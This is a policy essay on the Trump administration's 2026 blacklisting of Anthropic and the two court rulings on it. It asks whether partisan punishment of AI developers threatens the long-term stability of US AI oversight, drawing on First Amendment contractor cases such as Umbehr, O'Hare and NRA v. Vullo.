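# Partisan Punishment of AI Developers and the Stability of AI Oversight in the United States

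## The argument and the background it needs

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump announced that the Department of Defense would stop working with Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that fire without human involvement. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it lets an agency exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts.

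The blacklisting raises two questions that concern more than one company. If a government punishes an AI developer for its politics, will the other party do the same to developers it dislikes when it takes power? And would such a cycle weaken the oversight that advanced AI may need for decades?

### Customer, overseer and party

The federal government buys from AI developers and oversees them, and control of it passes between two parties. The combination of these ordinary facts causes problems.

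The federal government is a large buyer of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least five agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Energy, were deploying or testing Claude when the dispute broke out. Claude was also the only AI model running inside classified defense systems, and Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic*. Customers want to use what they buy as they see fit, and the Pentagon asked AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful purposes". There is a serious case for that demand, because voters elect a president, not a vendor, to direct the armed forces.

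The government has so far overseen AI developers mostly by agreement. In an executive order of June 2, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month six companies, including Anthropic, signed a safety accord with the White House. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges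 remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The companies negotiated those dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A later president could therefore dissolve it without asking Congress.

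Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, as reported in MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). In January 2027 they will take over the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Control of the agencies goes with the presidency, which can next change hands in January 2029.

A military customer may want a safeguard removed that a safety regulator would want kept. An op-ed in the Miami Herald went further, arguing that the case for regulating AI assumes a government that restrains companies on the public's behalf, and that this assumption looks weak when the same government blacklists a company over its safeguards. The writer also saw the official meaning of AI safety shifting from protecting the public toward keeping systems controllable by the state.

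Party control creates a different difficulty. Any effective overseer must be able to punish a company that behaves dangerously, but a party in office has friends and enemies among companies. When it punishes one, outsiders have to work out whether the motive was safety or partisanship. The staffing of the administration's task force does not make this easier. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that one of its leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer discussing voluntary commitments with the task force is thus talking to an official who could open a case against it. There may be nothing improper in this, since the FTC has relevant expertise, but it is less clear that such commitments are voluntary.

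### The tools a president already has

Presidents and agencies have several powers over AI companies that require no new law, and these powers differ considerably in scope.

The mildest measure is the choice of supplier. An agency can pick one vendor over another or end a contract, within the rules of federal procurement, and the company loses only that business. Exclusion from supply chains goes further because it also binds the government's other contractors. To impose it under federal law, military leaders must find that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a national security system in order to spy on it or degrade it, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). The government had taken comparable measures against the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2020 and the American subsidiary of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, in 2024. Hegseth claimed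 that, under the measure against Anthropic, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could compel a developer to supply the government, whereas a ban shuts the developer out. The act lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other customers.

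The government needs few resources to start an investigation. An agency such as the FTC can demand documents and testimony before it accuses a company of anything, and the company faces legal fees and uncertainty even if no case follows.

Export controls had long applied to goods, software and technical knowledge crossing borders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended them with a letter to Anthropic requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff inside the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considered two steps novel: treating an AI model as an item under export law, and treating remote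 access to it as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Commerce restored access for selected partners on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic accepted conditions that included finding and fixing security problems, as DW reported.

Executive orders are instructions from the president to the executive branch. They can be issued and revoked quickly. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on the first day of his second term. They also constrain the president who signs them less than one might expect. The order of June 2 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but the export letter followed ten days later. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics called the letter licensing by another name.

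Each of these powers can harm a developer even if a court later rules against its use, because a judgment that arrives six months later does not fully repair the damage. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicted that Anthropic would win its lawsuit over the blacklisting, but argued that the announcement alone could still frighten off investors and business customers.

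The export episode also shows why not every government action that hurts a developer should be read as punishment. According to press accounts summarized by Mayer Brown, the letter followed a report that researchers had bypassed the models' safety guardrails, gaining access to their ability to discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. The firm thought the government's fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, though it could find no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreign person worldwide. Either an overseer worried about dangerous capabilities or an official with a grudge could have sent that letter. Much of the difficulty in the wider argument arises because the same action can fit both motives.

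### What oversight of advanced AI involves

An oversight regime is the lasting set of rules, bodies and practices by which government tests, monitors and can restrict advanced AI. Most proposals share four elements. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Developers report serious incidents to the government. Security rules guard against theft of the models, above all their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). An official can delay or stop a release.

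Bills before Congress combine these differently. As of December 2026, three of them would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills leave testing to independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

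AI oversight has supporters in both parties. The SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor, and in September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Passing a bill has been harder. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

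Supporters of binding rules start from the size of the risk. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included consumer groups and the Institute for Family Studies described the risks from the most advanced systems as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). The coalition asked for enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

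The expectation that this will take decades is an inference from the nature of the hazard. A test result covers one model, and a more capable model with new abilities may follow within months. Older models stay in use, and knowledge of how to build them spreads. So long as capabilities keep growing, inspections have no obvious end date. Someone who expects the decisive developments within a few years could still care about continuity, because even a short period can include an election. Most measures in the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it early in 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, just before a presidential election, and the next administration would handle most of the enforcement.

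### The five premises

The argument that partisan punishment endangers this kind of oversight runs as follows.

1. The US government has punished an AI developer for partisan reasons. It used an executive tool to hurt a company because of its political views, speech or allies, beyond what a legitimate purpose needed.
2. Such acts weaken forbearance, the practice of not using a power to its legal limit in the expectation that rivals will hold back too. They also serve as political precedents: past acts that make similar ones easier to justify or expect, whether or not a court has approved them.
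3. The other party, once in office, will answer with equal or wider use of the same powers.
4. Oversight of advanced AI needs a consistency that outlasts turnover, the transfer of the presidency or Congress from one party to the other.
5. Repeated partisan punishment damages that consistency.

If all five premises hold, punishing a developer today makes the oversight of AI less reliable later, including for the party that did the punishing. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three. But some premises could be weakened without defeating the argument. A rival party responds to what it believes happened, so a blacklisting with an innocent motive could still provoke retaliation if Democrats took it for a partisan attack. Punishment by one party might also do harm even if the other never copied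 it.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about motive, and people who have looked closely at the case disagree about it. On a Brookings Institution podcast, Valerie Wirtschafter said the dispute was "obviously about the politics of AI" and pointed to a perception in the White House that Anthropic was close to the Biden administration. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California finding does not settle the premise, because a government can retaliate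 against a critic without caring which party the critic favors.

Premise 2 combines a historical claim, that restraint has worn away after earlier breaches, with a prediction that it will do so here.

Premise 3 is a prediction, and the earliest evidence does not favor it. The news site NOTUS reported that within about a week of the blacklisting, some congressional Democrats were presenting themselves to AI companies as the more reliable partner. Representative Sam Liccardo of California promised an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would stop the Pentagon from retaliating against technology companies over contract disputes. That limit would also restrain a future Democratic administration. But these Democrats were out of power and defending a company their opponent had attacked. The harder test would be how a Democratic president treats a developer with close ties to Republicans,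 which cannot happen before 2029.

Premise 4 is a judgment about what oversight requires, and it depends on a forecast of how long AI will stay dangerous. Premise 5 is a causal prediction, and the early evidence for it is mixed. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada responded to the June shutdown by warning against relying on any one supplier, which suggests that abrupt American interventions reduce trust abroad. But at home, Anthropic signed the September accord with the same administration that had blacklisted it seven months earlier. The company either still saw value in cooperating or felt unable to refuse, and how candid it will be with its overseers depends greatly on which explanation is right.

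## What separates partisan punishment from an ordinary government decision

In the first premise, partisan punishment means using an executive tool (a power that needs no new law) to hurt a company more than a legitimate purpose requires, because of the company's political views, speech or allies.

This definition leaves out a good deal of bad behavior. A senator who insults a company on television has not used an executive tool. An agency that retaliates against a vendor for complaining about late payments has acted badly, perhaps illegally, but the complaint was not political. And if a vendor leaks classified files, barring it from classified work goes no further than protecting classified information requires, even if the official who signs the order also dislikes the vendor's politics.

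The word "because" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. It means that officials would have acted differently, or stopped sooner, if the company's politics had been different. Nobody can observe what they would have done in that case, so applying the definition mostly involves finding indirect evidence of it.

### Four decisions that resemble it

Governments often drop suppliers, usually for ordinary reasons. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake* (1996), the Supreme Court mentioned several good ones, including increasing competition and trying someone new. Declining to buy becomes punishment when the reason is the supplier's politics rather than its product. With AI, the two can be hard to distinguish. An agency that tests a model, finds that it slants its summaries of legislation, and buys another is making an ordinary purchasing decision, but it would be punishing the developer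 if it skipped the test and rejected the model because of the founder's campaign donations.

Enforcing a general rule also differs from partisan punishment, because the rule applies to every firm that meets its terms. Ideally, officials wrote the rule before they knew which firms it would affect. The Pentagon can partly defend its actions on this ground. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. But the department had been pressing Anthropic for such terms since the previous fall, so it knew that at least one company would object.

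Elections are supposed to change policy, and policy changes cost some companies money. The Court in O'Hare contrasted a contractor whom officials had singled out with people who bear the ordinary risks of the political process, such as businesses in a region where the government builds few public works. An AI developer that loses sales because a new administration cuts research budgets is in the same position as those businesses. It has no grounds to claim it was punished, even if most of its staff voted for the losing side.

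Agencies also enforce rules selectively for reasons unrelated to politics. They cannot pursue every violation, so they go after the largest firm, or the one with the clearest evidence against it. Politics can also prompt an investigation without deciding its outcome. In *NRA v. Vullo*, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), the Supreme Court recounted that a New York investigation of insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, began after a gun-control organization tipped off prosecutors. The tip was politically motivated, but investigators found real violations of insurance law. Regulators would miss many such violations if they ignored every tip from a company's opponents.

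### Five tests

Officials' statements are the most direct evidence of motive, but they are an unreliable guide because politicians insult people for many reasons and careful officials say nothing. Judges disagree about how much to infer from them. In the Anthropic litigation, the California court treated insults about the company's ideology as evidence of retaliation, while an appeals court in Washington wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging executive action, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The content of an insult matters more than its harshness. A complaint that a company funds the official's opponents suggests a political motive, whereas a complaint that it overcharges the government suggests a contract dispute.

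A measure's breadth is harder to fake, and can be judged by comparing the measure with the problem that officials say it solves. A fear that a vendor might interfere with weapons systems could justify removing its software from those systems, but it gives the National Endowment for the Arts no reason to stop using the same software to design a website. That example comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some overbreadth has an innocent explanation, since officials in an emergency may not yet know how far a problem extends. Breadth that remains after the facts are known is much more suspicious.

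Skipping the usual procedure can also be a sign of partisan punishment. The government normally gives a contractor notice and a formal chance to respond before debarment, a long-term ban from federal contracts. But a missing notice proves little by itself, because some laws allow exceptions. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency head delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires it, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency head must still find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It is therefore more useful to check whether the official gave a reason for acting quickly and considered milder measures.

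Another kind of evidence is how the government treats similar firms. According to the NRA's complaint in Vullo, the New York State Bar Association and the New York State Psychological Association, among others, offered insurance similar to the NRA's. The complaint also alleged that the regulator had offered to ignore similar policies unconnected with the NRA. Such comparisons are harder in AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they sell them on different terms. An official can nearly always find some difference between the disfavored company and the others.

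The last test is whether the officials would accept the same act from the other party against a company they like. Courts do not apply this test, but people sometimes pass it in practice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), better known for liberal causes, represented the NRA in the Supreme Court, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of NRA in Free Speech Case*. The Biden administration's chief Supreme Court lawyer also sided with the NRA on the coercion question, against an official who had served a Democratic governor.

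This test could fail if both parties get used to punishing companies. Officials may then honestly answer that they would accept the same from their opponents, and the test would not detect partisan punishment where it had become normal.

### What the law requires

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech, and a company can sue over such retaliation. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, as quoted by Reason, the company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The California court used a slightly different test, in which the action must be enough to deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking and the speech must have been a substantial motivating factor.

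Causation usually decides the case. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Mt. Healthy City Sch. Dist. v. Doyle* (1977), the person suing must first show that protected conduct helped motivate the government's decision. The government can then still win by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision anyway.

For a long time it was unclear whether any of this protected government employees. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1892 that a policeman may have a right to talk politics but has "no constitutional right to be a policeman". The Supreme Court later abandoned that view. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), it weighed the employee's interest in speaking about matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services well, which the State Bar of Michigan summarizes as "efficiency and integrity".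 *The Most Important Public Employment Law Case* (2010), from the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, gives *Pickering* that title. A public employer may not forbid speech merely because it disagrees with the content.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to contractors in *Board of Comm'rs, Wabaunsee County v. Umbehr* (1996). Umbehr hauled trash for six of the seven cities in a Kansas county. He criticized the county's three commissioners over landfill rates and alleged mismanagement of taxpayers' money, both at their meetings and in local newspapers, and he ran for a seat on the board. In 1991 the commissioners voted two to one to end his contract.

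The Court held, seven to two, that the First Amendment protects a contractor in Umbehr's position. He first had to show that his speech on a matter of public concern had motivated the termination, not merely preceded it. The county could then defend itself by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or by showing that its legitimate interests as a buyer outweighed his interest in speaking. Judges were to view the county's interests with deference.

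Umbehr had asked for a stricter test, under which the government would have to justify any retaliation for political speech as narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That is about the hardest standard to meet in American constitutional law. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court said this standard would apply if the county had used its sovereign power against him as a citizen. But the county had acted as a customer, and the government has more latitude in that role. The Court also limited its ruling to existing commercial relationships and left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has any protection. A new AI developer that has never sold to the government could therefore find it harder to sue than an established vendor.

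O'Hare, which the Court decided together with Umbehr, concerned political allegiance more than speech. A towing company had been on an Illinois city's towing list since 1965. When the mayor ran for reelection, his campaign asked the owner for a contribution, but the owner refused and put up the opponent's posters. The city then removed the company from the list. The Court held that if the city did this in retaliation, it violated the First Amendment unless it had a justification other than dislike of the owner's politics.

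When officials punish an AI vendor for criticizing them, judges weigh the vendor's speech against the government's interests. They skip that weighing when the punishment is purely for supporting the other party, and the government must instead show that political allegiance is a reasonable requirement for the work. It is hard to see how it could be one for a company selling a language model. Real cases may well involve both criticism and party support, and the Court accepted that judges would then have to do the weighing.

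One lower court had doubted that contractors needed this protection, reasoning that a sensible contractor stays friendly with both parties. The Supreme Court replied that wronging contractors who take sides is not excusable just because others have learned to avoid such treatment.

The Vullo case concerns government pressure applied through third parties. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, was investigating the NRA's insurance programs when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. According to the NRA, Vullo then told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms paid fines totaling $13.3 million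 and agreed not to offer even lawful NRA-endorsed insurance programs.

All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could condemn the NRA as forcefully as she liked, but she could not use her regulatory power to make others punish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as the line between attempts to "convince" and attempts to "coerce", and in the Court's view an offer of leniency can coerce as effectively as a threat. It also did not matter that the NRA's insurance had broken the law. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that coercing a third party is not in itself a First Amendment violation, because enforcing the law often involves coercion. She thought the lower courts should consider the retaliation claim separately and look closely at causation.

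The NRA gained less from this than the unanimous vote suggests. In July 2025 a federal appeals court granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The court thought the link between enforcement against insurers and harm to the NRA's speech was "markedly attenuated", according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Trump announced the ban on Anthropic four days later. An official considering whether to pressure a company's business partners could reasonably conclude that a judge might order the official to stop, but that the official would face little personal liability.

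Illegal retaliation and partisan punishment overlap but are not the same. Umbehr could win his case without showing any partisan motive, because landfill rates are a matter of public concern but not obviously a partisan one. A company can also suffer partisan punishment and still lose in court because it was a first-time bidder or could not prove officials' motives.

### One case, varied

Suppose that a company named Alder sells a federal agency a model for searching documents, and that Alder's chief executive campaigned against the president.

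If the agency cancels the contract and says nothing, the sensible presumption on these facts alone is that it made an ordinary purchasing decision. That presumption could be wrong, because a government can punish a company without announcing it, as the city in O'Hare could with a towing company. It would help to know whether Alder's product had been performing well and who replaced it. If the agency kept a costlier vendor with the same faults and a friendlier chief executive, the presumption weakens considerably.

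Now suppose the agency cancels and its head calls Alder a gang of partisan radicals. Alder loses the same business, but it now has evidence of motive. That evidence may be enough to make the agency prove that it would have canceled anyway, and a budget memo from before the campaign might prove that. If it does, the cancellation was not partisan punishment, however ugly the language. The political effect could be quite different, because members of the other party will hear the insult and probably never read the memo. This variation may therefore do more than any other to make Alder's allies want revenge, even though it changes the least for Alder itself.

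In another version, the president bans Alder from all federal work. Some conduct would justify that. If Alder had defrauded the agency, other agencies would have good reason to avoid it, and the ordinary debarment process exists for such cases. But a complaint that the search tool misses documents has no bearing on whether the Forest Service can use Alder's translation software. The complaint explains the cancellation but not the rest of the ban. Given the president's grievance, politics is the most likely explanation for the rest, particularly if nobody gave Alder a chance to respond.

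The government's position is weaker if it orders other companies to drop Alder. It can still claim to act as a customer when it tells a contractor not to put Alder's software into a system the government is buying. But when it tells the contractor to stop using Alder in the contractor's own payroll department, it is no longer choosing what to buy. The deference that government buyers receive under Umbehr has little basis there, and if the order carries a threat and aims to punish Alder's speech, it closely resembles what the NRA alleged in Vullo. Of the five variations, this is the clearest case of punishment. Such an order would be innocent only if Alder's software posed an unusual hazard, such as a hidden flaw that spreads to any network the software touches.

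In the last and hardest variation, Alder's model helps a user attack a hospital's computers, and an agency whose head despises Alder opens an investigation. The agency would be failing at its job if it let the model's failure go in order to look impartial. The best evidence of whether it is acting from partisanship is how it treats a comparable failure at a company it likes, but the remedy matters too. An order to fix the fault fits the problem, while an order that also requires Alder to dismiss its chief executive's political adviser does not. A legitimate investigation can therefore lead to a partly partisan penalty.

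### Mixed motives and well-connected companies

Someone could object that this is normal in politics, since officials nearly always have several reasons for what they do. A president who campaigned against "woke" companies will have political thoughts about most of them. If any political motive makes a decision punishment, almost every decision qualifies, but if any legitimate reason excuses it, almost none do, because a competent lawyer can always supply such a reason.

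The rule from Mt. Healthy avoids both extremes by making the outcome depend on what officials would have done without the improper motive. Umbehr adds that the government must show it would have ended the contract given what officials knew and believed at the time. Facts discovered afterward may reduce what the contractor can recover, but they are not a defense. This makes it harder for officials to punish first and look for reasons later. They can still prepare paperwork in advance to justify the decision, and they control most of the evidence.

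It helps to apply the question to each part of a measure separately. An agency might well have canceled Alder's contract anyway, but never have banned Alder from working with other agencies. The definition includes the phrase "beyond what a legitimate purpose needs" so that a sound motive for the cancellation does not excuse the ban.

Partisan punishment is hard to separate from an ordinary government decision when a company's political view and its business position are the same thing. Anthropic's limits on military use are contract terms, but they also express what the company believes. The appeals court in Washington treated Anthropic's refusal to drop them as a contractual matter. According to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor left open whether such limits are themselves protected speech. The free-speech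 group FIRE (2026) argued in a court brief with the libertarian Cato Institute and others that a developer's choices about its model's safeguards are expressive.

If use limits are speech, an agency that rejects a model because of them is acting on protected expression, and even a routine purchase could end up in court. If they are only contract terms, an official who dislikes a company's values can write a clause the company is certain to refuse, then punish the refusal. The first problem looks more manageable because Umbehr already requires judges to defer to the government's reasonable needs as a buyer. The best protection against the second is probably to examine how broad the government's response is, since an agency that can't get the terms it wants only needs to buy elsewhere.

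Another worry is that a developer with powerful friends could fund campaigns, criticize the administration loudly and then describe every investigation, even a justified one, as revenge. Justice Antonin Scalia made a related argument in dissent from both 1996 cases. He wrote that contracting laws are detailed and fairly predictable, while a broad constitutional rule leaves officials unsure what they may do, and "uncertainty breeds litigation". He also thought contractors needed the protection less than employees did, because a lost contract is rarely a company's entire business.

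The majority answered that governments had long lived with competitive-bidding laws without facing too many lawsuits, and that baseless claims would be easy to defeat because there are many legitimate reasons for a contracting decision. That seems broadly right for trash hauling, but it is less reassuring for AI developers, which can afford to pursue a weak claim for years.

But the tests protect an outspoken company less than the objection assumes. Under Umbehr, a company's earlier criticism of the government does not prove why an investigation began. Vullo states that advocacy groups have no immunity from investigation. A judge who finds that part of a penalty was retaliation can also strike that part and leave the order to fix the fault in place. The tests may still lead cautious officials to prefer investigating companies that will not sue, which would do the most harm when a regulator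 has only days to stop a dangerous release.

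## The blacklisting of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Two federal courts have ruled on the blacklisting of Anthropic, one mostly for the company and one for the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, gives the fuller account of the facts. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, on facts that neither side can seriously contest, so both sides accept much of Lin's chronology, although the government rejects her conclusions.

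### From contract to ultimatum

The Trump administration was at first a satisfied customer of Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the government's central purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The Pentagon's security service had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

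Anthropic restricted the military's use of Claude throughout this period. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and could not technically block a prohibited use.

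In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

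Amodei's reasons for the two limits differed in kind. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, which is advice any supplier might give about its product. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That is a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and a department demanding all lawful uses was bound to reject it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

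The argument became public in January. In a long essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

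Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger. They can be partly reconciled, since a government could believe that it badly needs a product and that the seller's conditions are intolerable, and so try to remove either the conditions or the seller. But the designation rests on a risk of sabotage, and it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the armed forces. The threats therefore look much more like bargaining than like a security assessment.

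### February 27 and the following week

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He also wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Trump replied on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. Besides the "radical left, woke" label, he called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and accused them of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying their terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out.

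A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many adherents who work on AI risk. He wrote that the company's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with it, and said the decision was final.

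Agencies began to comply that day. The personnel office blocked Claude on its systems, the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". None of these agencies had reported a security problem with the company.

The Pentagon produced its reasons afterward. On March 2, Michael signed a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the underlying determinations until March 19, ten days after it sued (Anthropic, 2026).

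Also on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here". Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two statutes with different targets

Hegseth relied on two laws, and much of the difference between the court rulings comes from their wording.

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law guards against sabotage by "an adversary", which the Defense Department's 2012 instructions described as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

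The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As the D.C. Circuit sets out, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design, operation or maintenance in order to disrupt or manipulate its use. The law can therefore apply to a supplier that is not an adversary.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
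|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense | Head of an agency |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the milder measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless urgency justifies a delay |
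| Reach | Supplies for the department's national security systems, including through subcontractors | The agency's own contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
| Challenge | Anthropic sued in an ordinary federal court | Only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither law lets the secretary stop other agencies from buying a product or bar defense contractors from using it in unrelated business. Section 3252 even excludes equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work.

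Few public examples show how officials normally use these powers. The *D.C. Circuit Review* on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes § 4713 as rarely used. The actions against Huawei and Kaspersky that commentators cite as precedents rested on other laws and concerned companies with foreign ties. Section 3252 also lets the department limit what it discloses about an exclusion, so there may be earlier cases that nobody outside government knows about. In some of those cases the statute also bars court review, though a Lawfare essay argued that Anthropic had several ways around that bar.

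### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because any challenge under § 4713 had to go to the D.C. Circuit. Its other suit, in California, covered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation.

Lin blocked all three on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. According to Law&Crime, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause.

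By August, when Lin adopted the injunction's reasoning in a final judgment, the government had given up much of its original security argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael had called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it and that an installed model does not change on its own. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government also conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other opaque AI model.

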